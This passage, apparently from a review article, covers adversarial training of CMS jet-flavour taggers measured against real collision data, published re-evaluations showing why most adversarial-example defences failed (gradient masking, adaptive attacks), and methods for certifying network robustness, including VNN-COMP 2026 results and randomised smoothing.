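| Charm against light | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.577 | 0.649 |

Unlike the smaller tagger, DeepJet lost up to 0.013 in AUC on unaltered jets. It was also easier to attack. An attack with a budget of 0.01 lowered its AUC for separating bottom from light jets by 0.077, more than the smaller network lost at a budget of 0.05. Stein attributes this to DeepJet having several hundred more inputs, although the two networks were also trained on different simulations.

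For the comparison with real data, CMS selected events recorded in 2017 in which one kind of jet is common:

- Events with a Z boson that decays to two muons contain mostly light jets.
- Events with a W boson and a jet that contains a muon are rich in charm.
- Events that also contain additional jets are rich in bottom quarks, many of them from top-quark decays.

For each score, CMS compared the histograms from simulation and data using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance used for the shuffle attack. The table gives the divergence in thousandths, with the ordinary network's value before the arrow and the adversarially trained network's after it:

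| Selection | Bottom against light | Charm against bottom | Charm against light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly light jets | 0.358 → 0.063 | 0.353 → 0.058 | 0.947 → 0.466 |
| Rich in charm | 2.632 → 1.887 | 2.350 → 3.074 | 2.263 → 1.766 |
| Rich in bottom | 3.506 → 3.329 | 2.528 → 3.005 | 4.820 → 2.924 |

Agreement improved in seven of the nine cases. For light jets, the divergence fell by a factor of two to six. The changes were smaller in the other two selections, and agreement for the charm-against-bottom score got worse in both.

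The network and the training simulation were the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training. But it gives no uncertainties on the divergences and shows only one network of each kind, so some of the smaller differences, such as 3.506 against 3.329, could come from chance or from variation between training runs.

Agreement with data also isn't enough on its own, since a network that gave every jet the same score would agree perfectly. The light-jet result is convincing partly because the network remained almost as good at separating bottom from light jets in simulation. In the charm selection, CMS found that the divergence increased even though the tagger did better on real jets, because the adversarially trained network accepted a larger share of charm jets in real data than in simulation. CMS doesn't offer the same explanation for the bottom selection.

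The talk also calls the assumption that simulation errors follow the steepest gradient "totally arbitrary and unlikely". It suggests a separate budget for each type of jet, because a budget of 0.01 worked almost perfectly for light jets but nearly over-corrected for charm jets.

### A transformer on the same data

Stein (2023), in *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, repeated the test with a Particle Transformer, a transformer network designed for jets. The paper mainly describes software that lets physicists test a tagger on real data days after training it, rather than months. CMS had previously chosen its taggers by their performance on simulated collisions and compared them with real data only afterwards.

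The ordinary and adversarially trained transformers performed similarly in simulation. On 2017 events with a Z boson and jets, the adversarially trained transformer agreed much better with the data for all three scores. Error bands wide enough to cover the ordinary transformer's disagreement with the data would also cover the adversarially trained one's, except in a few sparsely filled bins at very low charm-against-light scores. Bands sized for the adversarially trained transformer would be too narrow for the ordinary one. Like the DeepJet test, this comparison changes only the training method, so it suggests that adversarial training can help more than one network design. But it covers only the light-jet selection, where DeepJet had improved most.

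The comparison also includes only statistical errors. Stein argues that systematic errors would affect both transformers equally, because the usual analysis doesn't rerun the tagger on inputs shifted by those errors. That is true, but the two networks should differ most in their response to shifted inputs, so running both taggers on such inputs would have been a more informative test.

### RobustParT and UParT

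CMS then adopted the method for the taggers it uses on collisions recorded since 2022. RobustParT is a small Particle Transformer trained adversarially. Its successor, UParT (Unified Particle Transformer), also identifies tau leptons and strange-quark jets and estimates jet energies.

The attack also changed over the same period. Stein had proposed replacing the sign step with the L2 step described earlier, which divides the gradient by its length. The thesis *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024) develops this into the Normed Gradient Method and uses it with a transformer. It describes the result as the first adversarially robust algorithm in the official reconstruction software of a high-energy particle detector. UParT uses a variant that, according to Sarkar's *UParT* (2024), preserves information about which features matter most.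 Stein says that keeping the gradient's proportions accounts for correlations between inputs, but it does so only by moving influential inputs further, because the step still doesn't recalculate quantities that depend on others.

CMS's *Run 3 commissioning results of heavy-flavor jet tagging at √s=13.6 TeV* (2024) compares three taggers with data from 2022 and 2023 in five selections. In four selections, RobustParT agreed "slightly better" with the data than DeepJet and ParticleNet did. In the fifth, which is rich in charm, the note describes all three as in reasonable agreement. RobustParT differs from the other taggers in both architecture and training, so this comparison can't show which difference caused the improvement.

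The efficiencies in CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) have the same problem. They give the share of bottom-quark jets that each tagger keeps in simulation, at four rates of accepting other jets:

| Tagger | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepJet | 0.936 | 0.828 | 0.667 | 0.485 |
| RobustParT | 0.909 | 0.817 | 0.687 | 0.530 |
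| ParticleNet | 0.952 | 0.858 | 0.706 | 0.512 |
| UParT, first version | 0.951 | 0.854 | 0.718 | 0.565 |
| UParT, second version | 0.955 | 0.859 | 0.734 | 0.596 |

RobustParT keeps fewer bottom jets than the older DeepJet at the loose settings and more at the strict ones. Adversarial training may have reduced its efficiency, but differences in the network and the rest of the training could also explain the pattern. UParT matches ParticleNet at the loose settings and beats it at the strict ones, so any remaining loss is small enough for other improvements to offset. UParT has almost three times as many parameters as RobustParT and trained on twice as many jets.

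According to the GitHub code description *Introduce Unified Particle Transformer AK4 jet tagger* (2024), UParT's developers combined adversarial training with domain adaptation, which penalises a network for treating simulated and real jets differently. An improvement in UParT's agreement with data could therefore come from either method. Sarkar's talk shows that UParT resists the attack much better than an ordinarily trained network, for both proton and lead-nucleus collisions, but this was not a test on real data.

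*Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (Sarkar, 2025) describes UParT as the best-performing CMS tagger for heavy quarks in the analysis of recorded data, and says that a light version of ParticleNet helps decide which collisions to record. *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (Seidel, 2026) reports that CMS has commissioned the new taggers. Both reviews say that adversarial training makes UParT robust against errors in the simulation, but neither measures how much it helps.

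### Correction factors from data

CMS still corrects its taggers with scale factors. Before correction, the scores of all three taggers in the 2024 note, including RobustParT, show similar mismatches with data in four of the five selections. Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, explains that CMS measures the scale factors on events rich in bottom jets, such as top-quark pairs, or charm jets, such as those with a W boson. CMS can derive one factor for each score threshold or correct the whole distribution of scores.

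A CMS scale factor is the efficiency in data divided by the efficiency in simulation, so a value below 1 means the tagger does worse on real jets. If real jets lowered the efficiency as much as the attack on the 2022 tagger did, from 73% to 60%, the factor would be 0.82. Errors on these factors add up when an event contains several tagged jets. If each factor is uncertain by 2% and the errors are fully correlated, the efficiency of selecting four bottom jets is uncertain by about 8%.

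De Moor (2024), whose thesis introduced UParT, says robustness is needed to improve a tagger's performance after calibration. As a made-up example, suppose an ordinary tagger keeps 80% of bottom jets in simulation and has a scale factor of 0.92, while an adversarially trained one keeps 78% and has a scale factor of 0.97, and both accept the same share of light jets in real data. The ordinary tagger performs better in simulation, but it keeps only 73.6% of real bottom jets, while the adversarially trained one keeps 75.7%.

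The tests on 2017 data don't include scale factors for the two kinds of training, so they don't show whether this happens in practice. Even if a factor were closer to 1, physicists would still have to measure it to know that. A smaller correction also doesn't always have a smaller error, because part of the error comes from the limited number of real jets and from uncertainty about which kinds of jet the selection contains. A robust tagger would probably help most with jets unlike those used for calibration, for which analysts have to extrapolate the factors.

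### Does resistance to an attack predict better agreement?

The DeepJet results give a rough check of whether resistance to attack predicts agreement with data. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack by 0.095 for charm against bottom, 0.072 for charm against light and 0.040 for bottom against light. The charm-against-bottom score gained the most, but it was the only one whose agreement with data got worse, in two of the three selections. Three scores from one network are little evidence, and at least one of the two declines partly reflects better performance on real jets, but the size of the gain under attack did not reliably predict agreement with data here.

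In 2022, Stein's group said that robustness and generalisation are not equivalent, and that their tagger would do better on real data only if simulation errors resemble the attack. Stein also acknowledges that adversarial methods can hardly handle differences between theoretical models, such as the number of particles in a gluon jet, and instead targets errors that a general smoothing of the network can reduce. The smoothing explanation fits the data better than the idea that the attack imitates real errors. Small detector and calibration errors shift many inputs slightly, and a network whose output changes slowly is less affected by these shifts, whatever their direction. If so, other ways of smoothing a network might work as well, but the tests on real data didn't compare adversarial training with any of them.

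All of the comparisons with real collisions described here come from CMS, so they don't establish that adversarial training would help ATLAS, whose detector and simulation have their own errors. Stein and colleagues' 2022 simulation used ATLAS settings, but it included no ATLAS data and was not a test by the ATLAS Collaboration. ATLAS could test the method by training the same network with and without adversarial training and measuring scale factors for each version. This would also supply the comparison missing from the CMS studies.

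## Why have most other defences failed?

Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy that Mądry's group reported for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017 by less than two percentage points. Most other defences from those years lost nearly all of their claimed robustness once somebody designed an attack against them. Many of them disrupted the attacker's gradients without moving the decision boundary away from the inputs.

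### How a defence can hide the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every input value to the nearest 0.05 before passing it to the logistic classifier from the earlier worked example, which has weights (1.5, −2.0, 0.5). Rounding leaves the input (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) unchanged, so its logit is still 0.8. Rounding also removes a change of 0.01 to any of these values, so the input gradient is zero. The gradient is zero almost everywhere else as well, because the logit changes only in jumps. The fast gradient sign method would add $\epsilon$ times the sign of zero, which is zero, and projected gradient descent would stay wherever it started. A test with these attacks would make the classifier look almost perfectly robust.

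But the decision boundary has hardly moved. The smallest L-infinity change that flips the predicted class has grown only from 0.2 to 0.225. The sign step against the undefended classifier led to (0.35, 0.35, −0.05). These values are also multiples of 0.05, so rounding does not change them and the logit is still −0.2.

Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker can get past it by nudging each input by 0.05 instead of 0.01. Nudging the first value then raises the logit by 0.075, which reveals its weight of 1.5. Another way is to apply the rounding when computing the classifier's answer but leave it out when computing the gradient. This works because rounding barely changes its input, so the gradient without it still points in a useful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this method Backward Pass Differentiable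 Approximation. They used it to break several published defences, including one that reduced the number of grey levels in a photograph.

Masking can also be unintentional, as with very large logits or a collapsed run of one-step adversarial training.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and his co-authors list five test results that suggest an attack is following bad gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step.
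- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole image.
- Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.

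One defence gave each class a binary code and trained several networks to predict the digits. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy under an L-infinity budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That budget is large enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a classifier can give only one label, so accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common classes. The developers had taken the falling accuracy curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues traced the problem to unnecessary logarithms in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). They removed the logarithms, improved the attack's loss and ran the attack several times from different starting points. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) fell from the reported 57% to below 5%.

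A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs, so their absence doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was so hard, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

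Some of the detectors were neural networks trained to separate altered images from originals. To evade one, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single network with one additional class, "adversarial". The logit of this class is the classifier's largest logit multiplied by $1 + D$, where $D$ is the detector's logit and is positive when it flags the input. If the classifier's logits are 6 and 2 and $D$ is 0.5, the additional class has a logit of 9, so the merged network labels the input adversarial. If $D$ is −0.5, the additional class has a logit of 3, and the merged network outputs the same class as the classifier. An ordinary targeted attack that succeeds on the merged network therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

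The table gives the average L2 size of the change that an attack needed with and without each defence:

| Detector | Data | Caught when the attacker ignored it | Change needed without it | Change needed to evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additional "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network on the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
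| Check for stable answers when neurons switch off at random | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The detectors that looked best against an attacker who didn't know about them were among the easiest to evade. The most effective approach was to check whether the network's output stayed stable when the network was randomly changed. On CIFAR-10, this forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them.

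The attacker doesn't need access to the detector. Carlini and Wagner trained a network with an additional class for adversarial images on half of the MNIST training data, then attacked it. 98% of the resulting images also fooled a network trained on the other half.

Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One used the fact that adversarial digits had unusual values in the least important principal components. This happened because the image border is almost always black in MNIST but not after a typical attack. An attacker can remove the difference by leaving the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 did not show the difference at all. Carlini and Wagner also tried a statistical test that compares two whole samples of images, much as physicists compare simulated and real events. It found no significant difference between 100 original digits and 100 altered ones, or between the CIFAR-10 test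 images and their altered versions, even with all 10,000 images.

### Obfuscated gradients in 2018

Athalye's group examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the group broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the group could not reduce their robustness below the claimed level.

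Several of the masking defences used randomness. One resized each photograph to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. Its developers tested it by attacking a small fixed set of these random patterns, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over randomly chosen patterns, a method called Expectation over Transformation, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another defence switched off neurons at random, and its developers tested it only with a single gradient step. Averaging ten random gradients per step and repairing a numerical fault reduced its accuracy to zero.

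Adding a masking defence to adversarial training can make the network less robust. One defence replaced every pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, and its developers claimed 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training. In their own tests, adversarial images made for another network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack did, which was a warning sign. Athalye's attack lowered it to 30%, below the 47% his group lists for adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had been too weak to find the adversarial examples that the network needed to learn from.

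### Weak adaptive attacks in 2020

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers tested against one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The group re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and found every one less robust than claimed. Most of the original evaluations had included an adaptive attack, but the developers had often borrowed it from work on a different defence or had not run it for long enough.

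In one of the thirteen defences, each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. This makes the loss jump when the input changes by much less than 0.1%, so a gradient is informative only very close to the point where it is computed. Tramèr's group smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. The adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

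Another defence flagged an image if random noise changed its logits in an unusual way. This can detect projected gradient descent, which produces abnormally confident wrong answers, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which produces answers that noise easily overturns. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, both with and without noise. The detection rate fell from the claimed 71.4% to zero.

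| Defence | Data and L-infinity budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel values as rows of bits, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning with a generative model (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Largest values only, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
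| Binary codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | Below 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixing with other images at test time | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |

### Cleaning the input

If adversarial examples lie outside the region of real images, a defence could move each input back into that region before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a generative model to search near the input for a more probable image. Its developers thought that nobody could attack the whole system, because the gradient would vanish as it passed through thousands of repeated computations. The cleaned image is close to the original, so Athalye's group computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Their attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no additional robustness.

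Defense-GAN, a similar method for MNIST digits, replaces the input with the nearest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect search would leave unchanged. The actual search was imperfect and often altered these images enough to undo the attack, so the researchers' best practical attack succeeded on only 45% of digits. A better search could therefore weaken the defence.

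More recent versions of this defence use diffusion models, a type of image generator. They add noise to the input, which drowns out much of the adversarial change, and then remove the noise over many steps. An attacker therefore faces both random noise and a long chain of computations. The methods from 2018 can handle both, but the attack has to average over many draws of the noise and account for the denoising steps. Otherwise, the evaluation can easily overstate the defence's robust accuracy.

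### Combining several networks

Another common defence is to combine several networks so that an attacker must fool more than one, but this can fail because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and an attacker can also attack the combined output directly. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences and found them not much stronger than their individual members.

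Tramèr's group re-tested an ensemble whose developers had trained its members to disagree about the wrong classes. Nothing in the design masked gradients, so the group mostly just ran the existing attack more thoroughly:

| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' attack, ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
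| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The ten steps in the developers' attack could together move a pixel by at most $\epsilon$, although the allowed range is $2\epsilon$ wide. In their results, the ensemble also appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.02 (30.4% against 27.8%). This was a warning sign, because such a result is unlikely for a defence that trains only on unaltered images.

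A third ensemble took a majority vote among three networks, two of which stored each number in only two to four bits. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities and reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a budget less than a third as large.

### Adjusting the answer at test time

A defence can also do extra computation on each input at test time. Mixup Inference blends the input with other images, in a ratio of 60% input to 40% other image, and averages the logits over 15 blends. This shrinks any adversarial change to 60% of its size. The developers tested it by making several adversarial examples separately and averaging them, but each came from an attack that handled the blending badly, so the average did little better. Tramèr's group instead averaged the gradients over the blends at every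 step of the attack. Robust accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the underlying network without blending. That network was already adversarially trained, which accounted for nearly all of the remaining robustness.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about newer defences that optimise the input or the network at test time. None of those tested improved significantly on an ordinary fixed network, and some made it weaker.

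### Retraining and detecting in physics

Bechtle and colleagues tried adversarial training and a detector against CONSERVAttack, their attack that nearly preserves histograms and linear correlations. On the Higgs task, they tested each of their ten networks on events made against all ten. These events fooled undefended networks about 70% of the time. Most were made against other networks with the same design but different random starting weights, so for those events the attacker knew the tested network's design and training data but not its weights.

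For the retraining, the group attacked the original network on its training events, added the altered events to the training set and trained a new network. They repeated this ten times with different attack settings, keeping the altered events from every earlier round. The fooling ratio fell to about 0.20 on average, or 0.15 if they picked the best round for each run. If they used the same test events to pick that round, 0.15 is slightly optimistic.

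The detector, which has the same layer sizes as the classifier, did better. Removing the events it flagged left a fooling ratio of 0.05 to 0.08.

These tests don't show that either defence would resist an attack aimed at it, because the group built the test events against the original networks and never attacked the retrained ones. Attacks aimed at the defended network can be much stronger. Images made on an ordinary network barely affected Mądry's adversarially trained network, while images made with that network's own gradients nearly halved its accuracy.

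The detector's test was equally easy, because CONSERVAttack was aimed only at the classifier. The MNIST detector that worked directly on the image was trained in much the same way. It caught 98% of examples made to fool only the classifier, then failed every time Carlini and Wagner included it in the attack. CONSERVAttack could also include its detector, by adding the detector's loss to the classifier's and changing an event until it fooled both. The event would still have to respect the limits on histograms and correlations, so the fooling ratio might stay below 0.70, but nobody has shown that it would stay near 0.08. Bechtle's group started with white-box attacks and found it very hard to make any network resist them.

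This gap matters less in physics than in security, because a simulation error can't respond to a detector or follow its gradient. Bechtle and colleagues chose sister networks because they consider them a more realistic model of such an error. It matters more whether the detector would recognise a real simulation error. It learned only from events that CONSERVAttack had altered, and on the Higgs task these can contain contradictions, such as a mass that doesn't match the momenta. A detector that relied on these contradictions would do well in the test but miss every realistic error, much as the MNIST detector depended on black borders. Such contradictions can't fully explain the detectors' success, because the detectors also beat guessing on the jet task, where contradictions are less of a problem.

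### The detector on real CMS data

Bechtle's group tested the detector for top-quark and W-boson jets on real collisions that CMS recorded in 2012, in events with a muon. They could not do this for the Higgs task, which has only simulated events. The detector had never trained on real events, but it accepted nearly the same share of them as of simulated events. At thresholds above 0.8, it still accepted about 80% of both. The results for real events varied more between training runs.

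This test could miss a small number of real events that resemble CONSERVAttack's. If 1% of real events looked altered, the accepted share would change by at most one percentage point, which could easily be less than the variation between runs.

Bechtle and colleagues also checked whether the ten detectors wrongly flagged the same unaltered simulated events. For example, if each detector wrongly flagged 5% of events and their mistakes were independent, about 105 of 10,000 events would get exactly three flags. Significantly more events got two, three or four flags than independent mistakes would produce. The group takes this to mean that some ordinary events look adversarial to the detector. That is plausible, but ten similar networks trained for the same task will tend to make the same mistakes on difficult events, so the excess doesn't show that anything is wrong with the simulation.

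Filtering also makes a search less sensitive. A strict threshold that keeps 80% of both signal and background reduces the search's significance, $S/\sqrt{B}$, to $0.8/\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$ of its original value. The group expects to lose few events in practice. A looser threshold would lose fewer events but also catch fewer altered ones.

### What a sound evaluation includes

Taken together, the re-evaluations suggest that anyone proposing a defence should:

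- State the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. The attacker should know everything except the random numbers that the defence draws at test time.
- Attack the complete, finished defence, and attack it again after any change.
- Choose a loss for which a higher value always means a more successful attack.
- Increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Making an attack take ten times as long doesn't make a network more robust.
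- Average the gradients of a randomised defence at every step.
- Include an attack that uses no gradients, and check that a very large budget reduces accuracy to guessing or below.
- Count an input as robust only if it survives every attack.
- Compare the result with the same network without the defence, and with adversarial training alone.
- For a detector, report the share of attacks it catches at a false alarm rate of 1%.
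- Use data harder than MNIST and publish the code.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace this work, because each of their thirteen attacks needed some tuning to the defence.

In physics, the evaluation should also include errors that don't come from an attack. For example, analysts could train the classifier and detector on jets from Pythia and test both on jets from Herwig. If the detector flagged the jets that the classifier misclassified because of the change of simulator, that would be direct evidence that it can recognise realistic errors. Bechtle's tests don't include this comparison.

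## What can be proved about a network's robustness?

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. A proof of robustness shows that no change to an input within a stated distance alters the predicted class. That distance is the input's certified radius. A classifier's certified accuracy at a given perturbation size is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that size. Its worst-case accuracy at that size lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

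Researchers can already prove a good deal, but mostly for small changes or for networks that make many more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

### Passing ranges through a network

A verifier, which is a program that searches for such proofs, starts from a range for each input instead of a single value. Take a neuron A with weights (1, −2) and bias 0.1, whose inputs can lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. Because the second weight is negative, the output is smallest when the first input is smallest and the second is largest:

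$$0.4 - 2\times 0.3 + 0.1 = -0.1, \qquad 0.6 - 2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5.$$

The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the range [−0.1, 0.5] into [0, 0.5]. The verifier repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for each logit. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest, the network classifies every input within the starting ranges correctly.

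These ranges always contain the true values, but they are usually too wide. Suppose a neuron B has the same weights and inputs as A but a bias of −0.1. Its range is [−0.3, 0.3] before the ReLU and [0, 0.3] after it. If the next layer computes A − B, the verifier subtracts the largest B from the smallest A and the smallest B from the largest A, and gets [−0.3, 0.5]. But A is always 0.2 larger than B before the ReLU, so the true range of the difference after it is [0, 0.2]. The calculated range is four times as wide because the verifier treats A and B as if they varied independently.

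The excess grows with depth. The width of a neuron's range is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. If the weight sizes in every neuron add up to 3, as they do for A, and the ReLUs cut nothing off, each layer triples the width. An L-infinity budget of 2/255 gives each pixel a range 0.016 wide. After seven such layers, the ranges are about 34 wide, which is usually far too wide to show that one logit is larger than another.

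The leading verifiers therefore bound each neuron's output with straight lines as well as constants. Let $s$ be A's value before the ReLU. For $s$ between −0.1 and 0.5, the ReLU's output is at most $\tfrac{5}{6}(s+0.1)$ and at least $\alpha s$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The next layer computes A − B, so the verifier subtracts B's lines from A's, and most of the dependence on $s$ cancels. With the best slopes, the computed range of A − B shrinks to [−0.05, 0.25].

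### Splitting the problem into cases

The remaining excess comes from ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative. Branch and bound picks one of these neurons and handles the two cases separately. If $s$ is negative, both A and B output zero, so the difference is zero. If $s$ is positive or zero, A's ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and the straight lines for B give a range of exactly [0, 0.2].

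| Method | Calculated range of A − B |
| --- | --- |
| Ranges only | [−0.3, 0.5] |
| Straight lines | [−0.05, 0.25] |
| Straight lines, after one split | [0, 0.2] |
| True range | [0, 0.2] |

If the classifier changed its answer when A − B exceeded 0.22, only the split would prove that the answer is safe.

Given enough time, a verifier that keeps splitting undecided neurons into active and inactive cases can settle any robustness question about a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons can produce more than a billion of them. Most verifiers also run an ordinary attack to look for a counterexample, since finding one ends the search.

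### What the 2026 competition solved

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares these programs on a common set of questions. Each question specifies a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. The verifier must prove that the condition holds for all allowed inputs or find one that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 conditions and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

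| Task | Weights and other constants | Inputs that can change | Time limit per question | Settled by the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
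| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The winner typically took about 2 seconds to complete a proof for the aircraft networks. Such proofs originally took verifiers between seconds and days. For the CIFAR-100 networks, proofs mostly took about 20 seconds and counterexamples about one second.

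The number of constants is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every question about VGG16, but fewer than two thirds of those about transformers some two thousand times smaller. The VGG16 questions ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. How loose the ranges are matters more than the number of constants, and it depends on the size of the allowed change, the kind of operations in the network and how its developers trained it. The shares in the table aren't certified accuracies. For example, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tasks and removed questions that a basic method could already prove.

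Verifiers can contain bugs. The competition includes a task with hidden counterexamples, and the winner gave one incorrect answer on it. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. This could be an advance, but the task's designers had removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks.

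### Certified accuracy beside tested accuracy

For one of the 2026 tasks, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify, with a method that includes the calculated ranges in the training loss. He describes them as state of the art for certified robustness. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each:

| Data and L-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified or undecided |
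| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns. At 8/255 these values are less than two points apart, so the true accuracy is nearly known. At 2/255 the wider network may be the more robust of the two, but the verifier left too many of its images undecided to tell.

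The best adversarially trained network, a large vision transformer, has a clean accuracy of 95.76% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255. This robust accuracy is more than twice the certified figure. Loose proofs can't explain the difference, because the certified networks can't exceed about 37% even if every undecided image is safe. They are therefore less robust than the transformer, unless AutoAttack greatly overestimates the transformer's robustness. Training for tight ranges favours small weights and simple functions, which probably lowers accuracy on difficult photographs. The transformer is far too large for current verifiers to prove much about it at this perturbation size.

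### Randomised smoothing

Verification has to follow every operation in the network. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority answer can't change within an L2 distance of

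$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input value, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability $p$. In practice, researchers set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which gives $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

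The proof identifies the worst network compatible with the vote. Suppose that 90% of the noisy copies of an input belong to class A, and an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$. Of all the networks that give this 90%, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. Its share for class A falls to $\Phi(1.28 - r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the share is 68% for a move of 0.4, and at 0.64 it reaches 50% and class A loses its majority. This worst case is a lower bound for every network with the same 90%, and it can't be improved without knowing more about the network than its vote shares.

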